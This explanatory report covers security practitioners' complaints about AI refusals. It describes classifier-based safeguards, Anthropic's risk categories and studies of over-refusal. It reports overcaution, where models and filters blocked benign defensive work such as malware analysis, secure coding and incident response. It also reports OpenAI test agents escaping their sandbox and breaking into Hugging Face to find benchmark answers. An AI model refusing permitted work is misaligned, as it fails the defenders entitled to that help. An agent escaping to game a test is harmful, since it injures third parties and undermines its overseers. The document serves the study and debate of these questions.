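# Security Practitioners' Complaints About AI Model Refusals

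## How a request for security help comes to be refused

AI models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini refuse some requests that their makers consider dangerous, including requests for help breaking into computers. People who break into computers lawfully, for a living or for sport, have complained since 2023 that these refusals stop ordinary work. A refusal here means that a model or its provider declines a request, either in the model's reply or through a separate filter that stops the exchange.

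The complaints come from several groups of people who all handle attack code. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In larger exercises, a red team plays the attacker while a blue team defends. Exploit developers write exploits, which are code or procedures that use a software flaw, for instance to gain access. Malware analysts take malicious software apart to learn what it does, often by reverse engineering, which means working out a program's logic from the finished program. Incident responders investigate a network after a break-in and have to read the intruder's scripts and tools to work out what the intruder did. Capture the flag (CTF) players compete to solve hacking puzzles on systems built for the purpose, which often requires writing a working exploit.

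Most security work is dual use, meaning that it can help both attackers and defenders. An analyst who wants to understand an obfuscated script and an attacker who hopes to reuse one may type identical requests. The analyst has a job or contract to do this work, but the text of the request doesn't show it.

### The layers a request passes through

Anthropic has described Claude Fable 5's filters in enough detail to follow a request through them. It released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which went only to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government put export controls on both models on June 12 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.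 The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with a stricter filter.

The model's own training is the first layer that can stop a request. Developers train models to decline certain kinds of request, and the model writes these trained refusals itself. In recent Claude models, this layer seems to account for few of the unwanted refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, includes a test with prompts that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer, run with the external filters switched off. Fable 5 declined 0.01% of them without product instructions and 0.59% with claude.ai's instructions. Because the prompts span 16 policy areas in seven languages, the test cannot show that the model never refuses a legitimate exploit question, but it does suggest that when a Fable user is blocked, the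 cause is more likely to be the next layer.

That layer is the safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes how it works in two stages. First, a lightweight detector called a probe, attached to the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text), screens all traffic. Anything suspicious then goes to a second language model, and the system combines that model's result with the probe's to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful security exchanges and on attacks generated by automated adversaries. It weighted the data toward long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it sees those as the route to widespread abuse.

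A block can therefore come well into a job. ExploitBench is a benchmark that measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at the benchmark, after an average of 27 turns.

In the web, desktop and phone apps, a blocked request goes automatically to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and the user sees a notice that this has happened. Developers who use Fable 5 through its API receive only a block with a stated reason, unless they set up this fallback themselves.

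In its launch post, Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than an outright refusal. That is surely right for a question about firewall settings, but Opus 4.8 is much weaker than Mythos 5 at exploit development. In Anthropic's test on known crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Opus 4.8, the older model, also has filters. For offensive work, Anthropic recommended using it with verified access, a scheme in which a provider checks who a user is and then blocks less of that user's security work.

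### Four categories of security work

The launch post described the trigger loosely, as a request "related to cybersecurity". In early July, after the model returned, Anthropic published a more detailed scheme with four categories and a long list of examples under each.

| Category | Examples from Anthropic's lists | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; writing or debugging malware; evading antivirus software; servers for controlling hijacked machines; moving stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
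| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; red teaming; bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws); exploit development; password attacks; finding flaws that other available models miss | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; gathering open-source intelligence; finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
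| Benign use | Secure coding; debugging; patching; log analysis; incident response; malware reverse engineering | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

A false positive is a legitimate request that the filter blocks as if it were harmful. By that definition, most of penetration testers' complaints are not about false positives. Anthropic acknowledges that the second category, which includes penetration testing, is part of security professionals' daily work, but it chose to block it because the classifier cannot establish who is asking or under what authorisation. Fable 5 is therefore following the policy when it refuses a penetration tester, whereas refusing a malware analyst is a mistake under that policy.

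Anthropic's lists of benign and prohibited uses state intentions, and its classifiers may not follow them exactly. *Cyber Verification Program*, an Anthropic help page updated in October 2026, warns users without verified access that the classifiers may interrupt "malware analysis or exploit validation", although the July list had classed malware reverse engineering as benign. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection, but justifies the ban by their potential for harm and their frequency in real attacks.

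Anthropic categorizes requests to look for vulnerabilities by how hard the flaw is to find. If many widely available models can find it, Anthropic would rather let Fable find it too, so that someone fixes it, but a request to find a flaw that only top experts could find belongs in the high-risk category. This is hard to judge in advance because nobody knows how obscure a flaw is before finding it. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic added a simpler test. Anyone may ask the model to look for flaws in source code, but the filters block the same search in a compiled program because Anthropic reasons that attackers more often lack the source.

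### The safety margin

A classifier of this kind in effect estimates how likely a request is to be harmful and blocks requests that score above a threshold its designers choose. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more ordinary work, and raising it lets more of both through. To reduce both errors at once, designers need a classifier that better distinguishes attacks from ordinary work.

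Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these requests the safety margin. A request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. For Fable 5, the company made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. It said the underlying model could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts, which made it unusually attractive to criminals. It added that a wide margin let it release the model's other abilities without waiting for a more precise filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) makes the same case for biology and estimates that the wide margin avoided a delay of weeks or months.

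Jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past safeguards, are another reason for a wide margin. Many of them carry a user only just over the boundary, and if the margin is wide, what lies there is probably harmless. Anthropic placed the Amazon finding in this class because its tests showed that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit. Although it regarded the behaviour as routine defensive work, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It admitted that the change would flag more harmless requests from programmers during routine coding and debugging. Dozens of security experts sided with the company against the export controls in an open letter asking the government to free the model, but they also described its guardrails as notoriously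 oversensitive, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

Fable 5.1 and its restricted twin Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in safeguards, so comparing their scores gives a rough measure of the spillover. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) cites a footnote in Anthropic's own results showing that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards fired on tasks with no security content. Fable 5.1 had this gap even though, by Anthropic's account, it produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than Opus 5, a less closely guarded model.

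The margin has since narrowed. In early testing of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% compared with 5.1, and the company described the safeguards as equally robust. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the classifiers still block penetration testing and exploit generation, and that Opus 4.8 still answers in Fable's place. The change therefore helps people whose requests were blocked by accident, but does little for practitioners whose work the policy explicitly excludes.

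### One penetration test, step by step

Suppose a company hires a tester to attack its network, with written permission and a list of the machines in scope, and the tester uses Fable 5 throughout.

The job starts with a scan to find which of the company's machines are reachable from the internet and what software they run. Anthropic's list puts scanning publicly accessible systems under low-risk dual use, so the request may well pass. It may also be blocked, because the filters block a large fraction of that category. A scan that is part of a declared penetration test also fits the next category up, where "penetration testing" is listed.

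Suppose the scan finds a web server running an outdated program. Asking what vulnerabilities that program has had is benign. Checking whether this server has one of them is low-risk if ordinary tools can do it. So far the tester has a list of suspected weaknesses, which an automated scanner could also have produced.

The job stops at the next step, which is to prove that one of the weaknesses is real by using it to get in. Writing the exploit is high-risk dual use, and Anthropic intended Fable 5 to block it. The same applies to everything the tester would do once inside: privilege escalation (turning an ordinary account into an administrator's), lateral movement (using one machine to reach the next) and persistence (keeping access after a restart). If the client also wants to know whether its defenders (the blue team) would notice a careful intruder, the tester needs to evade the antivirus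 software, and asking for help with that falls under prohibited use.

Fable 5 can help again with the final report, which has to cover what the client should patch and how it should reconfigure its defences. Both tasks are on the benign list, though a passage that retraces the attack in technical detail could still fall within the safety margin. The model can therefore help with the beginning and end of the engagement, but requests from the middle, the part that distinguishes a penetration test from a vulnerability scan, go to Opus 4.8 or return an error.

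### What the 95% figure measures

At launch, Anthropic reported from early data that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. The penetration-testing firm CovertSwarm replied the next day, in its *Claude Fable 5*, that for anyone running security work "that 5% is the job".

The arithmetic supports the firm's point. If *s* is the share of all sessions that involve security work and *p* is the share of those sessions that fall back, security work contributes *s* × *p* to the overall rate, which Anthropic put below 5%. If security made up 2% of sessions, all of them could have fallen back and the overall rate could still be below 5%. If it made up 25%, fewer than a fifth of them could have. The launch post gives neither *s* nor *p*, so the figure is compatible with almost any experience a security professional might report.

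The figure also combines security fallbacks with those for biology and chemistry and those for suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The figure counts sessions, so a session with one interruption counts the same as a session with twenty. It also predates the July classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged flagged more harmless coding requests.

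One practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK read Anthropic's launch figure as a "roughly 5% false-positive rate" and objected that legitimate security prompts had triggered the filters far more often in testing. That observation and Anthropic's figure can both be true. A false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks, whereas the launch figure covers all sessions, and its fallbacks include requests that Anthropic meant to stop.

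## What penetration testers, exploit developers and CTF players say is blocked

Practitioners' accounts provide some of the information missing from Anthropic's launch figure. The earliest accounts are from ChatGPT's first months, more than three years before Fable 5.

### Refusals in 2023 and 2024

In early 2023 Casey and Chamberlain, two security testers at Airbus, tried ChatGPT on four machines from Hack The Box, a training site whose systems are deliberately vulnerable. They report in *Capture the Flag with ChatGPT* that they began every conversation by explaining that a security researcher was taking part in a CTF. On one machine they found a blog with an outdated booking plugin and asked whether that version had any known exploits. ChatGPT declined, citing OpenAI's usage policy, so they found a working exploit online. Later it decoded a file for them but left out passwords, including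 one they needed for the next stage, and refused on ethical grounds when they asked to see it. Yet on another machine, after the same explanation, it suggested an attack that worked and a way past the target's detection system.

A player at BSides SF, a security conference in San Francisco, had more success that April. *Capturing the Flag with GPT-4* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved some of the competition's challenges outright and wrote useful scripts for others. But in several cases ChatGPT stopped with an error. One error came after the player asked for code to get past a filter against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants a script in someone else's web page. The player suspected that the request was too obviously about hacking. An error message is weaker evidence of blocking than a written refusal, because a technical fault could produce the same message.

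The chatbots of the time also differed from one another. *Using Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Capture-The-Flag Challenges and Certification Questions* (Tann, Liu and colleagues, July 2023) tested ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, on seven CTF puzzles. ChatGPT solved six, Bard two and Bing one. One puzzle used Shellshock, a flaw made public in 2014 that lets an attacker run commands on a web server. All three chatbots explained how to scan the server and identified at least one vulnerability from the results. When they were then asked for a command to exploit the flaw, ChatGPT supplied one, Bing declined, saying the answer would violate its safety policy, and Bard replied that it did not have the capacity to answer.

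Only Bing's reply is clearly a refusal, because Bard's could also mean that the model did not know. The researchers also worded the third question differently, asking ChatGPT for an example of the attack but asking Bard and Bing what to run against a particular machine, identified by its address. The second wording sounds more like a live attack, which may explain some of the difference. Tann and colleagues report that ChatGPT also refused, on ethical grounds, when a player asked directly how to attack a website.

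*PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a widely used tool for AI-assisted penetration testing, mentions refusals only briefly. It first tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard on 13 vulnerable machines, with certified testers carrying out the models' suggestions. Its discussion section notes that certain models avoid producing specific hacking content and attributes this to OpenAI's efforts to keep its models from writing malicious exploits, but it gives no count. The most common reason trials failed was that the model lost track of earlier results (74 cases), followed by faulty commands (55). Refusal is not among the six causes listed. The paper lists only the top causes, so refusals may still have occurred, but the models' limited ability was clearly a bigger problem.

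In February 2023 Chris Anley of the security consultancy NCC Group advised in *Security Code Review with ChatGPT* against using ChatGPT to review code for security flaws, because it did not really work. Three years later he was objecting to refusals instead. A tester loses little when a model refuses a task it would have failed anyway, so refusals became a bigger problem as the models improved.

Some early refusals affected people who were not attacking anything. In *ChatGPT frequent requests refusals* (2024), a user reports asking ChatGPT for a system-wide version of a debugging feature that browsers already offer. They wanted to decrypt network traffic from their own computer, apparently to see what it sent during printing. ChatGPT refused, calling the request unethical and illegal. An article on longform.social, from 2025 or later, describes refusals closer to professional work. It says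 red teams could not get help with phishing simulations, the fake scam messages that companies use to test their staff, and penetration testers could not get proof-of-concept exploits for authorised jobs. The article presents both as routine problems but doesn't give a model, prompt or date for either.

### Lost sessions in Claude Code, April 2026

The complaints of April 2026 concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can work through long tasks in a user's own files. On April 6 PiunikaWeb reported that people who develop exploits and analyse vulnerabilities had found it blocking tasks that had worked a few days earlier. The error message referred to "violative cyber content" and Anthropic's usage policy. Tim Becker, who raised the problem on X, had tried to resume several exploit-development sessions and got the same error every time.

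The researchers were especially annoyed that even a simple follow-up message could fail if anything earlier in the conversation counted as a violation, and that they then had to start the session over. One called this "absolutely obnoxious".

Starting again is a serious setback in exploit development. After a few hours, a session may contain crash reports, notes on how the program uses memory and several drafts whose failures were informative. The model needs this material to choose its next step, and a new session begins without it. The researcher can paste it back in, but that material may well include whatever triggered the block.

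Programmers outside security research ran into the same filters. The developer Theo reported that Claude Code stopped with an error when asked to analyse its own source code, and a GitHub user described agents failing when they encountered security-related content in a codebase. Ordinary software often contains such content, including login checks and tests for known attacks.

Anthropic acknowledged on its help page that the new cyber protections it was introducing might flag some legitimate defensive work and vulnerability research. It offered a form for requesting an exemption, but PiunikaWeb could not find out how long approval took.

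Becker objected that the blocks affect the wrong people. He argued that real attackers host their own models, and that no sophisticated attacker would waste a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, by asking Anthropic's public service to write the exploit. His second point is persuasive for attackers who already have a zero-day, which loses its value once an outsider learns of it and reports it. It is less persuasive for those who hope the model will find a flaw, or who want an exploit for a public flaw that many companies haven't patched yet.

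### The first days of Fable 5, June 2026

Security researchers were complaining about Fable 5 within two days of its release. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* notes that the model was online only briefly before the June suspension. These complaints are therefore first impressions of a filter that Anthropic replaced in July.

The researchers complained mainly that the filter blocked harmless work along with dangerous work. The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* (2026) gives reading a blog and reviewing code as examples. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team, who goes by "Chompie", said that Fable 5 rejected even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche of Tolmo asked for secure code, and the system passed his request to a less capable model. He thought the filter was reacting to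 keywords but called this understandable at such an early stage.

The block Suiche reported is hard to defend under Anthropic's policy, which lists secure coding as a benign use. His theory that keywords trigger the blocking is an outsider's guess. Anthropic describes a trained classifier, which doesn't have to depend on particular words, although a poorly calibrated one could behave as if it did.

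Palmiotti's case may have a different explanation. Security researchers often publish working exploit code on their blogs, and when a model opens such a page, the code becomes part of the classifier's input. The page could then trigger the filter even if the request is harmless. This would still frustrate anyone whose job includes keeping up with published research, and the same page opens normally in a browser.

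### Anley's argument for exploits, July 2026

By late July Fable 5 was back, and several people who find or exploit flaws for a living had spoken to TechCrunch. Antipov (2026) described their objections on the Russian site SecurityLab in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* ("Want to test an exploit? First prove to the AI that you're not a villain"). Anley, by then NCC Group's chief scientist, made the most developed objection.

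Anley's starting point was that it is hard to confirm that a bug is dangerous without trying to exploit it. A person or model reading code can identify suspected flaws, but an attacker may be unable to reach the faulty code, or the flaw may depend on a rare configuration or not allow the action that the developers fear. The tester checks by attacking the system under controlled conditions. A successful attack shows what an intruder could do and therefore how urgent the repair is. After the developers patch the flaw, the tester can repeat the attack to check that it no longer works.

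If a model describes a suspected flaw but won't help exploit it, the defender still doesn't know whether the flaw is real. Suppose a review produces forty suspected flaws and the developers can fix five before the next release. Working exploits would show which ones an intruder could use. Without them, the developers may fix flaws that nobody can reach and leave a serious one open.

Antipov credits Anley with only the first step of the argument and presents the rest as explanation. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) ("AI increasingly refuses to help with cybersecurity"), published a day later in Ukrainian, attributes the whole argument to Anley. It is so similar to Antipov's report that it hardly counts as independent confirmation.

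The argument for proving that a flaw can be exploited is strongest when a repair is expensive or risky, or when an outside tester has to convince a reluctant client. It is weaker when the fix is a single line, because the team can make the change without proof. The argument also doesn't address Anthropic's reason for blocking exploits, which is that the classifier cannot determine who is asking. An intruder would take the same first steps to find out whether a suspected flaw works.

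Other practitioners were blocked earlier in their work. An employee of a smartphone component maker said one model stopped as soon as it detected a security task, which made it almost useless for a full search for bugs. Antipov noted that such limits are most noticeable at organisations outside the verified-access schemes. Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat, argued that these policies push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models, which they can run on their own machines.

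Some researchers did not find refusals a serious obstacle, because they used AI only for preparation, such as explaining unfamiliar code or writing a helper tool, and looked for the vulnerability themselves. Paolo Stagno, chief technical officer of Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits for unpublished flaws, said that his colleagues used the leading cloud models mainly for reverse engineering. He said they preferred to find bugs and write exploits on local systems to protect confidentiality. An unknown vulnerability can be worth hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and sending it to an outside service risks a leak. Crowdfense would presumably keep that work in-house even if the cloud models never refused a request.

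### Different answers on different days

In the July reports, people in the industry also complained that responses were unpredictable. The same request might get a detailed answer one day and a shortened, safe version or a complete refusal on another, even for users the provider had already verified. Specialists then spent their time rewording requests and proving that their work was lawful instead of analysing code.

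Antipov names nobody who experienced this and gives no example of a repeated request, so the scale of the problem is unknown. It is plausible, though, because models usually generate answers with some randomness, so a borderline request can succeed once and fail the next time. Providers also change their filters, as Anthropic did between June and July. The same request may also get a different result after a different conversation, if the filter considers earlier messages.

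An unreliable tool can be harder for a professional to plan around than a restrictive one. A tester who knows that a model never writes exploits can set aside time to write them by hand. But if the model helps on Monday, the tester may promise a client a result by Friday and then find that the model will not continue.

### A one-line fix, November 2026

*Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, 2026) describes an engineer responsible for a commercial product who asked Claude Code in November whether there were any easy security improvements to make. A news story about hackers raising the temperature of supermarket freezers in Estonia had prompted the question. Claude Code found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped the work after the engineer told it to go ahead.

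The post also describes a second kind of block. When a popular exploit affects software that the engineer's company uses, the engineer wants to know whether attackers could adapt the published code to work against the company's services. Claude refuses to help and suggests an older model, which also resists. techtipsy finds both blocks equally absurd because in each case the engineer was protecting a product they controlled. Under Anthropic's rules, patching is benign, but adapting an exploit is exploit development, which Fable 5 blocks on purpose.

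### Thin evidence on Gemini and competitions

The evidence on Google's models is much weaker. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that an August update made the Gemini app refuse harmless requests. The app treated one user's question about converting a document to Markdown as a "security risk". In the reviews that followed, the app's Google Play rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. These were general users, many of them writing fiction, so their experience is weak evidence of how Gemini handles a penetration test. Bard's ambiguous reply in 2023 is more relevant, but it came from a much older model.

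The CTF accounts are just as old, since the Airbus testers, Tann's group and the BSides player all used models from 2023. Fable 5's record on ExploitBench suggests that players who rely on it today would probably be refused more often, because many challenges require a working exploit and the filter cannot verify that the target exists only for a competition.

### Four kinds of complaint

The complaints fall into four kinds, which have different causes.

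| Kind | Reported example | Status under the provider's rules |
|---|---|---|
| False positive on harmless work | Suiche's request for secure code; the one-line fix | An error |
| Intended block on offensive work | Becker's exploit development; the exploits Anley needs | The policy working as written |
| Inconsistency | The same request answered one day and refused the next | Not an error in itself |
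| Lost session | Claude Code rejecting follow-up messages in April | Not an error in itself |

Only false positives are errors by Anthropic's own standard, and the company knowingly accepts some of them to maintain a safety margin. That standard comes from the scheme Anthropic published for Fable 5 in July 2026, so applying it to the April complaints means judging them by later rules. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Antipov lists vulnerability research, malware analysis, reverse engineering and checking patches among the tasks OpenAI permits, while controlled exploit development requires a higher level of access.

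When a model refuses a request one day and answers it the next, either response may be the error. If the request was for help with patching, the refusal was a false positive, but if it was for an exploit, the filter failed when the model answered, even though the tester will see the refusal as the problem. For low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning a public server, neither response is necessarily a mistake, because Anthropic intends to block only some of it.

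When a filter ends a whole session over one step of an exploit, the researcher can lose hours of legitimate analysis, even if the policy justified blocking that step. A provider could reduce this loss without permitting anything new, for instance by letting the user remove the blocked step and continue.

A more accurate classifier would not help Becker or Anley, because they develop exploits and it would block that work more reliably.

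## Refusals in malware analysis and incident response

Malware analysts and incident responders have a stronger complaint than exploit developers do, because Anthropic's July scheme lists their work as benign. But they have to give a model the attack code if they want its help studying someone else's attack.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI first said publicly on July 21 that the agents were its own. It had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. The agents got out of the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions, and broke in to look for them.

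According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), responders used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. They needed to reconstruct the order of events and identify which passwords and access keys the intruder had touched and which actions were decoys. The agents at first ran on commercial models, and they had to submit large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the system that the intruder had used to control hijacked machines. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

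The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later report, which puts the final count at about 17,600 actions. According to the report, open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, deciphered most of the code that the agents had encrypted.

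Hugging Face did not at first name the models that had refused. In its later report, it wrote that Anthropic's Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze's summary of the same report, adds that the safeguards treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one.

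By Anthropic's standard for Fable, these blocks were errors. The company had published its list of benign uses only days before the break-in, so the list already applied, unlike in April. A classifier whose training favoured long agent tasks might plausibly make this mistake, because Hugging Face was submitting thousands of commands from such a task, and a record of an agent's attack may closely resemble an attack in progress.

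### Whether the switch cost time

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, says that the change of models delayed the response. Hugging Face mentions no delay in its disclosure. It says that AI analysis did in hours what usually takes days, which let the team match the attacker's speed. The failed attempts and the move to a new model must have taken some time, but Hugging Face doesn't say how much, and its account is consistent with either minutes or several hours.

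Any delay from the refusals probably affected the reconstruction of the intrusion more than the eviction of the intruder, because the responders were already acting against the intruder when they obtained the agents' logs. They recovered the logs from a machine outside their own network, during what the later report calls "our counter-intervention to stop the intrusion". A slower reconstruction could still matter, because a company needs to know which credentials an intruder has touched before it can be sure it has replaced them all.

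Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that responders in the middle of an incident cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said. Delangue runs a business built on open models and has long opposed restricting them, as Forlini noted in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, went further and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle.

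The company's disclosure does not support Sacks's conclusion. The company wrote, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," and advised defenders to choose a capable model and test it on their own machines before they need one. This advice is more practical for companies with the hardware and staff to run a large model than for small companies.

Hugging Face also pointed out that a usage policy had hindered its investigators but not its attacker. It guessed that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, but OpenAI had switched off its own safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that its filters for ordinary customers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. In preliminary tests, a second model that reviews risky actions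 would have caught most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI checked. OpenAI was assessing its own products, and the filter result covers answers to the benchmark rather than the break-in itself. Still, safeguards like those that obstructed the investigation would probably have interrupted the attack.

### OpenCode, October 2026

Three months later, attackers breached OpenCode, an open-source programming agent. They got into an older system on the night before October 17, and the breach affected 1.4% of the users of its online platform, Console, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026). Some of these users had stored API keys there, which are codes that let a program use an AI service and bill the owner's account. Poireault reported in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) that the exposed keys may have included ones for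 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini. Users soon found charges of hundreds of dollars.

InternetUA's *Чергова діра в безпеці. Хакери зламали консоль OpenCode* (2026) ("Another security hole. Hackers broke into the OpenCode console") relays a TechCrunch report on the breach. According to co-founder Dax Raad, the attackers then kept trying to break into the project's systems for 48 hours, and the team had to run defensive AI agents around the clock. OpenCode's developer said that models helped at first but began refusing in the middle of the incident, and that verified access improved matters.

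A model that stops helping partway through an incident can leave responders worse off than one that refuses from the start, because they have already organised their defence around it. This can happen even if the provider has not changed its filters, since a filter that considers earlier messages has more text that could trigger it as a session grows.

InternetUA concludes that companies without verified access struggle to defend themselves against large AI-driven attacks. OpenCode's experience is consistent with this, but it is only one company. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* briefly reports another case, in which the writer's team had its "own version of Hugging Face's experience" with closed models. Malware authors have also tried to provoke refusals so that an AI scanner declines to examine their code.

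### A count from a student competition

Incidents like these cannot show how often models refuse defenders. In 2024, Meta's CyberSecEval 2 measured a "false refusal rate" on synthetic security prompts. Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, used real prompts in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026). They took 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student blue teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Each conversation consists of one prompt and one reply.

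The replies came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers searched each reply for phrases typical of refusals, and each prompt for words that indicated its subject, for attack vocabulary and for claims of authorisation.

| Group of conversations | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6% |
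| System hardening (closing off weaknesses in a machine's settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary / without | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation / without | 21.8% / 11.6% |

The overall figure of 12.2% covers flat refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and answers too generic to use. Campbell (2026) calls all of these "outright refusal" in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for Scale AI's blog, but the paper's definition is broader.

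The refusal rates for individual tasks depend on how the researchers sorted the prompts. They assigned a prompt that fitted several categories to the first match on a fixed list, which began with malware analysis and ended with log analysis. A student's question about log entries from a breach therefore counted as incident response. Log analysis kept only the prompts that matched no other category, which may explain much of its 0% refusal rate. The paper's text also omits the number of prompts in each category, and the 43.8% rate for system hardening could reflect only seven refusals out of sixteen prompts.

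### Attack words explain few of the refusals

Campbell and colleagues found that models refused prompts containing at least one of eleven attack words, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", 2.72 times as often as prompts containing none. The words may cause the refusals, as Suiche suspected of Fable 5's filter, but the correlation alone doesn't establish this.

The researchers' own test suggests that refusals depended on more than attack words and claims of authorisation. They trained simple classifiers to predict which prompts the models had refused, giving each classifier different information. They scored the results by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A classifier given only whether a prompt contained attack words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572.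 One that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers, scored 0.827.

Both results make sense because the attack words were rare. If a share *x* of the prompts contained one, then 30.5*x* + 11.2(1 − *x*) = 12.2, the overall refusal rate in percent, so *x* is about 5%. That is roughly 120 prompts, of which the models refused about 36. The other 255 or so refusals, seven out of every eight, were of prompts that contained none of the eleven words. An attack word made a refusal much more likely, but a classifier that looked only for such words would miss most refusals.

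Embeddings can capture that a question is about keeping access to a machine or guessing passwords even if it contains no listed word. Refused prompts also had a higher share of refused prompts among their nearest neighbours than answered prompts had (32.7% against 12.3%). Campbell and colleagues infer that the models learned to avoid a region of meaning close to harmful requests, and that attack words matter because they move a prompt toward it. They do not establish exactly what defines the region. An embedding also reflects topic and style, so a high score shows that refusals follow a pattern but not what in the prompts triggered them.

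Campbell's blog post nevertheless keeps the simpler explanation that the models "rely heavily on surface‑level lexical cues". If that were true, defenders could solve most of the problem by choosing different words. But rewording would not help malware analysts if the models respond to meaning, because the subject of their work is itself close to harm.

### Claims of authorisation

Models were more likely to refuse students who said they had permission, rejecting 21.8% of prompts that contained a claim of authorisation, against 11.6% of the others. One possible explanation is that students mention permission when they are about to ask for something risky. To test this, Campbell and colleagues had the prompts rewritten to remove the claim but keep the technical request. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which closed most of the gap. The researchers suggest that the claim marks a request as sensitive,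 or that models have learned to treat it as a warning sign because attackers often make it falsely.

However, the effect is based on few prompts. The published rates imply that about 130 prompts contained a claim of authorisation, so the fall from 21.8% to 13.7% amounts to about ten replies. The study's highest rate, 50% for prompts with both an attack word and a claim, is consistent with five refusals out of ten. The study also had no control that reworded the prompts but kept the claim, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer wording.

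The search for claims of authorisation was also loose. It matched "our network", "competition" and "defender" as well as "authorized" and "blue team", so a question about Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, would apparently have counted as one.

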